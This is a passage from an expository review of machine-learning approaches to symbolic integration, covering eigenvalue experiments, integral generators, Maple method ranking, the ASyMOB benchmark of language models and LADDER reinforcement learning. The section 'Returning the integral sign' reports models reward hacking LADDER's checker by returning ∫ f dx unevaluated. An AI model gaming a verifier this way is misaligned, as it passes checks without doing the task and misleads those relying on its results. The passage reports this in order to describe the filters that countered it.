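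Charton then trained more networks on other distributions, with the same model dimension, number of attention heads and number format. To make each matrix, he took a random symmetric matrix, replaced its eigenvalues with numbers from the chosen distribution, and rebuilt the matrix using the original eigenvectors. The Laplace distribution in the table has a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides. Each cell gives the percentage of matrices solved.

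| Training matrices | Wigner test | Positive eigenvalues | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wigner, one range of entries | 100 | 0 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Wigner, many ranges | 98 | 0 | 60 | 59 | 53 |
| Wigner and positive | 99 | 99 | 23 | 23 | 20 |
| Wigner and Gaussian | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 90 |
| Wigner and Laplace | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Laplace only | 99 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 96 |

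Training on many ranges of entries fixed the scaling failure. The resulting network solved at least 97% of Wigner matrices at all three scales in the comparison, but still none of the matrices with only positive eigenvalues. Adding positive matrices to the standard training set taught the network to solve those, but the scores in the last three columns stayed about as low as before. Lample and Charton saw a similar result when they added FWD data to the integrator's training set. The score on FWD problems rose, but this did not show how the integrator would do on a fourth kind of problem.

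The network trained only on Laplace eigenvalues solved at least 96% of every test set in the table, including four kinds it had not trained on. This is hard to reconcile with the view that transformers trained by maximum likelihood can't generalise outside their training distribution. Networks with the same architecture and training objective solved 0% or 100% of the positive matrices, depending on the training data.

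Training coverage probably explains part of this. If Charton drew the five eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix independently, about one Laplace matrix in 32 has only positive eigenvalues, so a training set of millions would contain many of them. Such matrices are much rarer among Wigner matrices, whose eigenvalues tend to spread on both sides of zero. The positive test set therefore had a new distribution for the Laplace network, but the network had already trained on matrices of that kind. This fits the idea of thin sampling, since the networks failed on cases that were rare in their training data.

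It is less clear how to apply the result to integration. Charton could use the theory of random matrices to decide which distributions to try, and he notes that out-of-distribution problems are hard to study in mathematics because nobody has a good measure of distance between problems. A single adjustable distribution covers eigenvalues quite well, but formulas vary in shape, functions and numbers all at once. The standard for eigenvalues is also looser, since 2.99 instead of 3 would count as correct, but an integral with a coefficient of 0.204 instead of 17/83 would not.

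### Wrong answers that are partly right

Charton also examined the errors on a harder task, in which the network had to write the eigenvectors (the vectors v) as well as the eigenvalues. On 10,000 new matrices, it solved 91.1% with a tolerance of 5%. Its eigenvalues were within 5% on all the matrices and within 0.5% on 99.4%, and its eigenvectors had the correct length, to within 5%, on 99.9%. Almost all the failures occurred because the eigenvectors were not at right angles to one another, as those of a symmetric matrix must be.

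The errors were regular enough that a user could spot nearly all of them from the output alone, by computing the condition number of its vectors. This number is exactly 1 when the vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and it rises as they tilt towards each other. It was below 1.035 for 98% of the correct answers and above 1.04 for 98% of the wrong ones.

In a third task, matrix inversion, the network solved 89.6% of the problems. The condition number of the input separated successes from failures equally well, so a tester could predict the failures without running the network. Charton attributes these failures to the mathematics and not to the transformer, because a high condition number magnifies small errors in any numerical method.

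The integrator often finds the right function but gives it the wrong coefficient. Its answer to 17·cos(83x) contains sin(83x), but with a coefficient other than 17/83. The network seems to have learned several parts of the calculation separately and one of them badly. If it were recalling whole answers to similar problems, it would be unlikely to get the 83 inside the sine right and only the coefficient wrong.

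However, Charton measured these regularities on matrices generated by the same process as the training data, so they don't show that errors are as orderly on unfamiliar problems. Some of the integrator's errors on such problems are less orderly. For example, it gave x²⁰⁵/205 as the integral of x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴.

### How the network reads and writes numbers

The integrator represents 83 as a sign and two digits. If representing numbers as digits makes division hard, a different format should help. Charton compared four formats. One turns 3.14 into five tokens: a sign, the digits 3, 1 and 4, and a power of ten. Another uses three tokens, because 314 is a single token. The most compact format uses one token for the whole number, but needs a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens.

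Two experiments differ almost only in format. Two networks with the same number of layers learned to multiply a 5 × 5 matrix by a vector, which requires 25 multiplications and 20 additions.

| Tolerance | Separate digits | Three digits in one token |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 81.6% | 99.5% |

With separate digits, the network got the approximate size of the answer right but lost accuracy at the last digit. This supports the explanation that digit tokens make exact arithmetic harder. But shorter formats are not always better. Charton reached high accuracy on multiplication only with these two formats, not the more compact ones. He tested every format on numbers from the training range, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a better format would help with coefficients in the thousands.

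Another of his tasks, transposing a matrix (turning its rows into columns), may help explain why the integrator fails on 17/83, which it only has to copy. Transposition only requires copying, and networks with a single layer did it with at least 99% exact accuracy on matrices up to 30 × 30. Accuracy fell when the matrices varied in shape and the network had to work out which rearrangement applied. On rectangular matrices with 5 to 15 rows and columns, it was 97.0% with separate digits. Transformers can clearly copy numbers, so the integrator's difficulty is more likely to be deciding when to copy and when to reduce.

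Charton describes the neural arithmetic logic unit, a type of network with arithmetic built into its structure. It keeps its internal weights close to 0, 1 or −1, so it can add, subtract, multiply and divide exactly, and it works on numbers far larger than those in its training data. He suggests that such units could be built into larger models. Adding one to an integrator would directly test the division explanation, since the rest of the model could stay the same.

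### Prefix notation and the order of symbols

To test whether the distance between operators and operands matters, Kubota and colleagues varied three choices in *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses*, which gives eight models:

- The network was either a transformer or an LSTM, which reads the tokens one after another and updates a memory as it goes.
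- The input was either a plain string of tokens or a series of small subtrees, each holding three neighboring nodes of the expression tree, so that an operator stays next to what it applies to.
- The problem was either in prefix notation or in reverse order, with each operator after its operands. The solution was in prefix notation in both cases.

Kubota and colleagues had 12,122 functions paired with their integrals, and used 9,697 pairs for training and the other 2,425 for testing. The paper's text gives accuracies for five of the models, from which the numbers of wrong answers can be calculated.

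| Network | Input | Order of the problem | Correct | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | plain string | prefix | 98.80% | 29 |
| LSTM | subtrees | prefix | 98.14% | 45 |
| LSTM | plain string | reverse | 97.98% | 49 |
| Transformer | subtrees | prefix | 97.73% | 55 |
| Transformer | plain string | prefix | 97.48% | 61 |

These results count against the explanation they were meant to test. The best single model used plain prefix notation, the format that Kubota and colleagues criticize. When operators were kept next to their operands, the transformer made six fewer errors, which could easily be chance, and the LSTM made 16 more.

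The type of network mattered more. The transformer made about twice as many errors as the LSTM on the same strings. Kubota and colleagues think this is because an LSTM learns the positions of tokens relative to one another, while the transformer adds a fixed label for each position. The size of the training set could also be responsible. Lample and Charton trained on tens of millions of pairs, and a comparison based on fewer than 10,000 may not hold at that scale.

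The kinds of error the models made support the notation argument somewhat better. On long problems, the models that read plain strings tended to leave out symbols or add extra ones, which Kubota and colleagues attribute to the distance between operators and operands. The subtree models were more likely to get a single symbol wrong, and to do so on short problems. Because the models failed on different problems, the eight models together missed only five problems when their answers were pooled.

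Kubota and colleagues also compared where the LSTM directed its attention when it produced cosⁿ(x)/x for n = 3 and for n = 4. Both follow from one formula:

∫ −cosⁿ⁻¹(x)·(cos(x) + n·x·sin(x))/x² dx = cosⁿ(x)/x.

The attention patterns for n = 3 and n = 4 were nearly the same except at the token for n, as would be expected if the network had learned a general formula in which the exponent can vary. But the training data contained small exponents like these, and the integrator also handles small numbers well. A test with n = 83 would be needed to show whether the network can apply the formula to any exponent. All the test functions came from the same collection as the training functions, so the high accuracies don't show whether the network generalises beyond that collection.

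### The RISCH and LIOUVILLE generators

If thin and biased sampling causes the failures, better generators should reduce them. Rashid Barket, Matthew England and Jürgen Gerhard have built two, and both rest on a theorem named after the mathematician Joseph Liouville. It states that if a function f has an elementary integral, the integral must have the form

v₀ + c₁·log(v₁) + c₂·log(v₂) + … + c_m·log(v_m),

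where the c's are constants and the v's are formulas made of the same ingredients as f.

Barket and colleagues call the first generator RISCH because it runs parts of the Risch algorithm on a problem that still has gaps in it. The generator chooses a denominator, puts unknown functions in the numerators, and works out which functions would make the problem solvable. Take the problem a(x)/(log(x) + 1), where a(x) is an unknown quotient of polynomials. The algorithm's test for an elementary integral requires x·a(x) to be constant. So a(x) = 5/x is allowed, and the generator can store

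5/(x·(log(x) + 1)), with the integral 5·log(log(x) + 1).

The choice a(x) = 1 fails the test, and 1/(log(x) + 1) has no elementary integral.

A squared factor in the denominator leaves much more freedom. In b(x)/log(x) + c(x)/log²(x), the function c can be any quotient of polynomials, provided that b(x) = C/x − (x·c(x))′ for some constant C. With c(x) = x and C = 3, the problem is

(3/x − 2x)/log(x) + x/log²(x), with the integral 3·log(log(x)) − x²/log(x).

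A longer c generally lengthens both the problem and the solution, so the generator can avoid the length bias of FWD and BWD. In a sample of 10,000 RISCH pairs, the problem and the solution differed in length by fewer than 10 tokens in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for IBP, the best of the three original generators.

The published version of RISCH works only with logarithms and exponentials, so it produces no square roots, and it has trouble with complicated denominators. LIOUVILLE, the second generator, is a refined version of BWD. It avoids most of the algebra by building an integral in the form that Liouville's theorem gives and then differentiating it.

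The difference from BWD lies in the logarithms. *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* gives the example 1/log(x) + 1/log²(x), which BWD could easily draw. Its derivative is

−1/(x·log²(x)) − 2/(x·log³(x)),

where every denominator contains log(x) at least squared. To get a term with log(x) to the first power, such as 1/(x·log(x)), the solution must also contain log(log(x)), and a random draw is very unlikely to add just the right logarithm. BWD data therefore has hardly any problems of this common type. LIOUVILLE takes the factors of its own denominator and adds their logarithms on purpose. It can also put everything over a common denominator, which shortens the problem, lengthens the solution and so brings their lengths closer together. Its problems are still longer than its solutions on average, and the paper says that no generator yet fills the gap between LIOUVILLE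 and FWD.

Both generators produce few near-duplicates. After numbers were replaced with placeholders, 97% of the 10,000 RISCH problems remained distinct, and no two problems matched in a sample of 100,000 from LIOUVILLE. The papers compare these results favorably with the overlap that Piotrowski and colleagues found in the original data, but the measurements differ because Piotrowski and colleagues searched training sets of millions of formulas. A problem is far more likely to have a near-duplicate in a set that large than in a sample of 10,000 or 100,000.

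Neither paper trains a network on the new data, so neither shows that the new generators make a network generalise better. The researchers later trained networks on this data, but for a different task.

### Letting the network choose the method

Maple has 13 methods for indefinite integration and tries them in a fixed order until one succeeds. Several methods may work on the same problem and give equivalent answers of very different lengths. For r²·cos²(x) + r²·sin²(x), Maple's usual order produces two long terms in which the sines and cosines cancel, while another method returns r²·x. In *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms*, a network predicts which method will give the shortest answer for each problem, and Maple then does the integration.

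This division of labor prevents the integrator's most typical failures. The network never writes a coefficient, so it can't turn 17/83 into 1/17. It also can't drop a term from a sum or repeat the digit 9 endlessly. Its input leaves out most exact numbers, because the researchers replaced every integer above 2 with a placeholder that shows only whether it has one digit, two, or more. 17·cos(83x) and 34·cos(77x) therefore become the same input, and the network can't succeed on one and fail on the other. If it picks a poor method, the user gets a longer answer or waits while Maple tries the next method.

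The training set contained a million problems, split evenly among six generators: RISCH, LIOUVILLE, the three from 2019, and one based on substitution. For example, substitution turns the known integral of cos(x) into the integral of 3x²·cos(x³). The researchers tested on 70,000 new problems from these generators and on 13,040 problems from Maple's test suite, which none of the generators had produced.

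Two of their comparisons hold the training data fixed. One compares networks that read a formula as a sequence with networks that read it as a tree. The tree transformer labels each token with its path from the top of the tree, as a series of left and right steps. In the tree LSTM, each operator combines the information from its operands. The tree versions did better in every comparison on both test sets, by a modest margin for the transformers and a larger one for the LSTMs. This is better evidence for the notation explanation than the subtree experiment, because some of the test data came from outside the generators. But the task was choosing a method, and writing a long integral symbol by symbol may depend on the notation in other ways.

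The other comparison changes what the network learns to predict. The researchers first trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each method to predict whether that method would give the shortest answer. These classifiers did well on the generated problems, but on Maple's suite only the tree versions beat Maple's fixed order, and by only a few problems. The researchers then trained the networks to predict which methods would succeed and to rank those from best to worst. The best network, the tree transformer, chose the best method for almost 90% of the generated problems and 73% of Maple's. Its answer was within 10% of the shortest length on 80.4% of Maple's problems, about 17 percentage points more than the fixed order.

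So changing the training objective made a large difference on unfamiliar problems, even with the same data. The yes-or-no classifiers had also trained on data from all six generators, which suggests that more varied data was not enough by itself. How much RISCH and LIOUVILLE contributed is unknown, because every network in the study trained on the same mixture. An experiment could isolate their effect by training one network with their data and one without, then testing both on Maple's suite.

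The drop from almost 90% to 73% also shows that the network still does worse on problems from a new source, even with the division of labor. But its mistakes are now much less serious. When it missed the best method on a problem in Maple's suite, it picked the worst one available only 26.5% of the time, and about two thirds of those cases offered only two methods. The researchers point out that 57% of the misjudged problems contained letters for unknown constants, which the training data lacked. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common such problems are in the whole suite.

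A simpler task for a network is to predict whether an integration method will work. Maple runs a quick check, called a guard, before some of its methods to avoid wasting time on ones that would fail. In *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines*, Barket, England and colleagues (2024) trained one transformer per method and compared them with the guards written by Maple's developers. For the method named after Barry Trager, the transformer predicted correctly 98.2% of the time and the guard 67.6%. The method succeeded on only 15.9% of the problems the guard approved, compared with 92.2% of those the transformer approved. The test problems came from the same six generators as the training problems, so the transformers may be less accurate on problems from real users. The transformers also took about 0.09 seconds per problem, while a guard takes around a millionth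 of a second, and the researchers had not yet measured whether using transformers would save Maple time overall.

Barket and colleagues also examined which tokens influenced the predictions. For the Risch method, the absolute value function always made the network less likely to predict success in the examples they looked at. Experts on the algorithm found this sensible, because the Risch algorithm is designed for elementary functions and there is no proof that it works with absolute values. In this case at least, the network had learned a real mathematical regularity from examples. Barket and colleagues suggest adding a check for absolute values to Maple's own code.

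Leaving the calculation to Maple is the better design for someone who needs reliable integrals. But such a system can never find an integral that all of Maple's methods miss, and finding integrals that existing software missed was much of the original appeal of having a network write the answer itself.

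## Tests of large language models, and training with a verifier

Large language models also write integrals symbol by symbol, but they have abilities that could prevent the neural sequence integrator's failures. They can write out intermediate steps before answering, such as moving the constants out of 17·cos(83x), and some can run programs, including SymPy. Michael Shalyt, Rotem Elimelech and Ido Kaminer of the Technion in Israel built *ASyMOB* to test how reliably language models solve symbolic problems after small changes to the problems.

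The latest version, from 2026, contains 35,368 problems derived from only 100 seeds. The seeds are 30 integrals, 23 differential equations, 22 series, 15 limits and 10 problems on hypergeometric functions. The researchers took 55 seeds from university-level problem sets and math olympiads and wrote the other 45 themselves. The problems contain no stories or diagrams, so a model can't fail by misreading one.

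### One seed and its variants

The researchers first added two to five unknown constants, written as letters, to each seed by hand. They wanted to change the formula but keep the method of solution the same. For example, x²·exp(x) could become x²·exp(Fx), because integration by parts still works after the substitution t = Fx. They would not accept x^(2B)·exp(x), whose integral needs the incomplete gamma function. This rule avoids the mismatch in SAGGA's search, which treated tan(17x²) as a neighbor of tan(x).

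One of the seeds asks for the limit, as x approaches 0, of

(2·tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²).

For small u, tan(u) is close to u + u³/3, so the expression in brackets is close to 1 + x²/12. Raising this to the power 3/x² gives a value that approaches e^(3/12), so the answer is e^(1/4). With three letters added, the problem becomes

A·(2·tan(Bx/2)/(Bx))^(3C/(Bx)²),

and the answer is A·e^(C/4). B drops out because Bx approaches 0 whenever x does. A program then generates all the other variants:

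| Type | Change | Example of an answer | Variants of this seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | keeps one, two or all three letters | A·e^(C/4) | 7 |
| Numeric, all letters | replaces the letters with numbers of equal length, such as 17, 91 and 57 | 17·e^(57/4) | 11 |
| Numeric, one letter | replaces one letter, such as C with 838310, and removes the others | e^(838310/4) | 30 |
| Repeated numeric | draws new two-digit and three-digit numbers, 50 times each | 17·e^(57/4) | 100 |
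| Equivalence, one letter | replaces one letter with an expression equal to 1 and removes the others | e^(1/4) | 30 |
| Equivalence, all letters | replaces every letter with an expression equal to 1 | e^(1/4) | 120 |

The numbers have up to ten digits. The program also makes a "zero-digit" version by replacing every letter with 1, which gives the seed with a few redundant symbols added.

The equivalence variants use ten expressions, five easy and five hard. An easy one is sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax). A hard one is

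sinh(log(Ax + √(A²x² + 1)))/(Ax).

The logarithm is the inverse hyperbolic sine of Ax, so its sinh is Ax, and the division leaves 1. The researchers confirmed that the models could simplify each expression when given it alone. A model that also solves the seed but fails the combination therefore fails much as the 2019 network did on sums. Davis had predicted that the 2019 network would fail on disguises of this kind, and *ASyMOB* tests language models on them.

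### Checking against a reference answer

Differentiation can check an integral but not a limit or a series, so *ASyMOB* uses reference answers. A program extracts the final formula from the tested model's response and converts it to SymPy's notation. When SymPy's converter fails, which happened in about 9% of cases, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the formula but doesn't check whether it is correct.

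SymPy then tries to simplify the difference between the answer and the reference to zero, or to any constant if the problem is an indefinite integral. A second check substitutes random numbers into both formulas five times and requires the values to agree to within 0.002%. For indefinite integrals, the two formulas must differ by the same amount all five times. An answer counts as correct if it passes either check, so a correct answer is seldom marked wrong because SymPy missed a simplification.

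The scores leave out responses that neither converter could handle, about 4% of all responses, and answers that neither method could check because of SymPy's limitations. For example, SymPy has trouble with very large numbers such as e^(838310/4), which has about 91,000 digits before the decimal point. The researchers say that the responses they couldn't convert were usually broken or irrelevant, so leaving them out probably makes the models look slightly better than they were.

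Each model gets one attempt per problem, so the scores should be compared with the 2019 network's results for its top answer, not for ten or fifty candidates.

### How much each change lowers the scores

The researchers tested 13 models, five of them both with and without code execution, for a total of 18 setups. The table gives the percentage of problems that each of nine models solved without code execution, followed by the average over all 18 setups.

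| Model | Seeds | Symbolic | Numeric | Repeated numeric | Equivalence | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 84.7 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 75.2 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 51.2 | 53.4 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 58.8 | 38.7 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 48.2 | 39.2 | 45.4 |
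| Llama 4 Scout | 65 | 50.6 | 48.2 | 36.7 | 28.5 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 21.6 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 17.6 | 3.8 | 11.8 |
| Average of 18 setups | 74.6 | 58.3 | 57.2 | 49.5 | 41.9 | 46.8 |

Every setup scored lower on each type of variant than on the seeds. So language models of this generation, like the 2019 network, failed more often when a problem's constants changed, even though the solution method stayed the same.

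Longer formulas explain only part of the drop. The zero-digit variants lengthen some expressions by just 3% to 4%, yet in some cases accuracy fell by half or more. Anyone who can solve a problem with letters can also solve the version with numbers, by replacing the numbers with letters, solving it, and substituting the numbers back. Yet 12 of the 18 setups scored lower on the numeric variants than on the symbolic ones. Long numbers probably explain much of this gap, because scores were higher on the numeric variants when the numbers had a single digit and took up as much space as the letters.

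The researchers take the drops as a sign that the models rely on memorized patterns. To test how much remembering a seed could help, they put the seed and its answer into the prompt for three models. Accuracy rose by 2, 27 and 43.5 percentage points on the zero-digit variants, but by only 2, 5.1 and 6.8 points on a mixture of harder variants. This is good evidence that a model couldn't score well just by having seen the seeds in training, but it doesn't show that memorization caused the failures. A solver that used the right method but occasionally made mistakes would also do worse on longer calculations, and *ASyMOB* scores only the final answer.

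Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini each solved about 78% of all the problems, 20 percentage points more than the next-best model. All three generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-V3, from the same family as DeepSeek-R1, scored only 45.4%, which suggests that training for this kind of reasoning accounts for much of the gap. Training V3 for formal proofs helped far less. The resulting model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, scored 46.3%.

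The researchers describe the gap as an apparent "regime shift in robustness" and say that it holds across the types of perturbation. The figures only partly support this. Equivalence variants make up 55% of the problems and account for most of the gap. On the symbolic variants, Gemini 2.0 Flash with code scored 71.9%, about the same as o4-mini's 71.8%. The three leading models had become good at recognizing complicated expressions that equal 1, but they still lost 15 to 23 points when letters replaced numbers.

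Integrals were the hardest topic. The setups solved 42.6% of them on average, compared with 59.5% of the limits. The three leading models solved 70% to 72% of the integrals without code, but 92% to 94% of the limits.

Small differences in these scores mean little because all the problems come from 100 seeds, and variants of the same seed tend to succeed or fail together. Treating the variants as independent would give a margin of error of about half a point, but the researchers put it at about 2.4 points after allowing for the shared seeds.

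### What code execution adds

To test the effect of code, the researchers told each of five models either to use Python or to solve the problem without a computer.

| Model | All problems, without code | All problems, with code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.8% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| o4-mini | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 69.5% |

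Using code more than doubled GPT-4o's score. SymPy alone solved 56.7% of the symbolic variants, 65.2% of the numeric ones and 21.9% of the equivalence ones, while GPT-4o with code scored 57.1%, 61.3% and 15.1%. The similarity suggests that GPT-4o mostly passed the problem to SymPy and returned the result, and that its score with code largely measures SymPy's ability.

The stronger models gained nothing from code, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost nine points. The researchers suggest that the problems these models still fail are usually ones SymPy can't solve directly either. That could explain why code didn't help, but not why Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower with it. The instruction to use Python may have led the model to use SymPy on problems it would otherwise have solved by reasoning.

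Algebra software also failed in these tests. SymPy could not reduce two of the five hard expressions to 1, and Wolfram Alpha gave a wrong answer to the three-letter version of the limit above. GPT-4o and Mathematica each failed on one integral. The researchers then told GPT-4o to simplify it with a substitution before using software, and Mathematica solved the simpler form. Such a combination can work, but one example is too few to estimate how often.

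### Differences from the tests of the 2019 network

Welleck and colleagues' hand-built suites and *ASyMOB* both change the constants in a problem but keep the method. Welleck and colleagues measured robustness on variations of problems the network had solved, while *ASyMOB* includes variants of every seed, even those the model failed. GPT-4o failed 60 of the 100 seeds without code, so much of its low overall score is unrelated to robustness. Dividing the overall score by the seed score partly corrects for this and gives about 0.82 for o4-mini and 0.42 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o also lost a larger share of its accuracy.

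*ASyMOB*'s failures are also harder to trace to a particular rule. The 2019 network's answer to 17·cos(83x) was wrong only in its coefficient, but a wrong answer to the three-letter limit could come from the expansion of the tangent, the handling of B or a copying error. Testing language models on the old problem families, such as k₁·cos(k₂x), would show more directly whether they repeat the 2019 network's mistakes.

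In return, *ASyMOB* covers unknown constants and disguised 1s, which the older suites left out. Every variant has a known answer, unlike SAGGA's mutated integrands. Generating a new set with different numbers takes under five minutes, so a company can't improve its model's score by training on the published answers.

### Training on easier variants

Simonds and Yoshiyama used a verifier to train models by reinforcement learning. In their method, LADDER, a model attempts problems, the verifier rewards correct attempts, and training makes attempts like those more likely. A correct integral gets the same reward whatever form it is written in, whereas the 2019 network's training gave credit only for the recorded solution.

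For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. The training program compares each answer's reward r with the group's average:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose one of four answers is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The correct answer then has a positive advantage and the others a negative one. If all four are wrong, no answer scores above the average, so the model learns nothing about integration from that problem. A model therefore needs problems it can solve at least occasionally.

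LADDER gets these problems by having a model write easier versions of hard ones. The model first lists ways to change an integral, such as lowering an exponent. A program then picks three to five of these changes at random and asks for ten variants at a time. To make the variants more diverse, it also varies the sampling temperature and tells the model to think like a particular mathematician, such as Euler. The variants get variants of their own, down to three levels. Simonds and Yoshiyama print this chain:

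(x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) → x²/(x⁴ + 1) → 1/(x² + 1) → 1/x².

The example shows how poorly the model estimates difficulty. The first denominator equals (x² + 1)², so the original problem simplifies to 1/(x² + 1), whose integral is arctan(x). The supposedly easier x²/(x⁴ + 1) is much harder to integrate, and the next variant is the original problem in a simpler form. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that many variants were harder than intended. In one experiment, a symbolic program couldn't solve about 8% of the variants within five seconds.

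In *VERIFY-RL*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the same weakness in differentiation problems. They required each subproblem to be simpler than its parent, to have a solution that appears in the parent's solution, and to follow from a rule of calculus. When a model wrote the subproblems, as in LADDER, 21.6% failed at least one requirement. When the researchers instead generated subproblems directly from the rules, accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 32% to 68%. This approach suits differentiation because the rules build a function's derivative from the derivatives of its parts, whereas integration has no such rule for products.

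### Returning the integral sign

In early training runs, models learned to pass LADDER's numerical check, which allows a relative difference of up to 0.01, without integrating anything. For example, they answered "integrate f" with ∫ f dx. Researchers call this reward hacking. Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject such answers and other degenerate ones.

Neither a tighter tolerance nor exact algebra would have rejected the answer ∫ f dx, which is true but useless. Its derivative is f, so SymPy's check would also find a difference of 0. The 2019 network could not have given this answer because it had no symbol for an integral. A verifier for a language model also has to check that the answer contains only the functions the tester allows.

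### What LADDER achieved

In the first experiment, Simonds and Yoshiyama trained the three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. They collected 110 integrals that GPT-4o could solve and Llama could not solve before the training. About half came from textbooks, and GPT-4o wrote the rest. They used ten of the integrals to generate about 5,000 variants for training and tested the model on the other 100.

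Training with problem variants raised Llama's accuracy from 1% to 82%. The untrained model had scored only 2% even with ten attempts per problem, so the training did more than help it choose among answers it could already find. When Llama trained on the ten original problems without variants, its accuracy never exceeded 3% and soon fell to 0%. The starting score was low because of how the researchers chose the problems, but the contrast between the two training runs is strong evidence that the variants helped. The trained model still struggled with integrals that combine several techniques.

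The second experiment tested a seven-billion-parameter model on the 20-problem qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee. Training on 9,000 variants of earlier exams raised the score from 50% to 73%. GPT-4o scored 42% and OpenAI's o1 scored 80%.

For each exam problem the model had failed, Simonds and Yoshiyama then trained it for 100 steps on about 800 variants of that problem. They counted the problem as solved if a correct answer appeared at any point. This raised the score to 90% on the 20-problem exam, where each problem is worth five points. The procedure is a form of search-and-verify with training between attempts, so the 90% isn't comparable with o1's score from a single attempt. Simonds and Yoshiyama also caution against a strict comparison because o1 had no numerical checker.

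Neither model was tested on altered versions of problems it had solved. Training on thousands of variants might well make a model more robust, but a high score on new problems from similar sources doesn't establish that, because the 2019 network also scored high on such problems and wasn't robust.

### Problems that come with their solutions

An unsolvable variant only wastes LADDER's computing time. Unsolvable problems do more damage when a program is rewarded for writing hard problems, because the easiest way to make a solver fail is to write a problem with no solution. SAGGA had this flaw because it counted every failure by the solver as a success for the search.

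Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, avoid it by requiring a solution with every problem. A language model called the setter writes an integrand f together with an antiderivative F. SymPy differentiates F and rejects the pair if the result doesn't equal f. If the pair passes, a second language model, the solver, attempts the integral several times. The setter's reward is

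- 0 if SymPy rejects the pair;
- 1 minus the solver's success rate if SymPy accepts it.

If the solver succeeds in two of ten attempts at a valid problem, the setter's reward is 0.8. The setter gets no reward for an invalid problem, even if the solver fails every time.

The setter starts from a known function, such as −1/x. In one of the printed examples, it made the integrand

(sin(log|x|) − cos(log|x|))/x².

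This integrand is the derivative of −sin(log|x|)/x, so the problem has a short solution that is hard to see. This is backward generation (BWD), except that the setter learns which solutions lead to difficult problems.

It can also share BWD's bias toward long problems with short solutions. The untrained solver failed every sampled attempt at one problem that came from multiplying the starting function by log(x) and writing out all three terms of the derivative. Over three rounds of training, the average size of the valid integrands grew from about 24 nodes to 44, so some of the added difficulty probably came from length.

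The setter first learned to write valid pairs, then harder ones. The solver didn't change while the setter trained, so its success rate must have fallen because the problems got harder.

| Setter's training step | Pairs that SymPy accepted | Solver's success rate on accepted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6% | 36.2% |
| 50 | 65.2% | 42.0% |
| 200 | 75.5% | 17.6% |

The solver then trained on accepted problems that it solved in some attempts but not all. Both models started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with four billion parameters. Lai and colleagues tested the solver on the two parts of the AntiderivBench benchmark and on their own Integral Stress Test, a collection of problems from textbooks and websites. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one attempt and with eight.

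| Training | AntiderivBench, Competition | AntiderivBench, Qualifier | Integral Stress Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 / 57.0 | 52.5 / 80.0 | 43.3 / 69.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 38.8 / 61.2 | 66.5 / 80.3 | 60.2 / 75.4 |
| R-Zero, best round | 30.7 / 56.3 | 62.8 / 81.6 | 52.9 / 71.6 |
| Setter with SymPy, third round | 51.0 / 71.4 | 74.6 / 84.4 | 67.8 / 83.1 |

R-Zero also uses a setter and a solver but has no independent verifier. It takes the solver's most common answer as the reference, so it can't keep a valid problem that the solver always gets wrong, and a common wrong answer can become the reference. Its lower scores support using an exact check.

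On the Qualifier problems, training raised the model's score by 22 points with one attempt but only 4 with eight. The model could already find most of those answers occasionally, and training made it find them more reliably. On the other two sets, the gains with eight attempts were larger, at 14 and 13 points, so the model also learned to solve problems there that it could not solve before.

Training on integrals also raised scores on five tests of programming, science and general knowledge, by 1.4 to 5.8 points. The comparison between methods calls for some caution because Lai and colleagues ran each round once and didn't give every method the same amount of computing. The benefit was leveling off by the third round, which added less than one point overall.

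### Newer models and untested failures

The newest models in *ASyMOB* date from 2025, and OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have since released stronger ones, so its average of 46.8% is not an estimate for the best models of late 2026. LADDER's comparison with o1 is out of date for the same reason. *ASyMOB* also repeats an earlier claim that current language models are incapable of "genuine logical reasoning". Its own results already cast doubt on that claim, since GPT-4o-mini solved 3.8% of the equivalence variants and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 84.7%.

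These results don't show whether newer models still lose accuracy when letters or long numbers are added to a problem. Testing one setup on all of *ASyMOB* cost between $16 and $1,849, so a new run would be affordable. None of the three projects repeated Welleck and colleagues' test on sums of solved integrals, so they don't show how a language model's failure rate changes with the number of terms.

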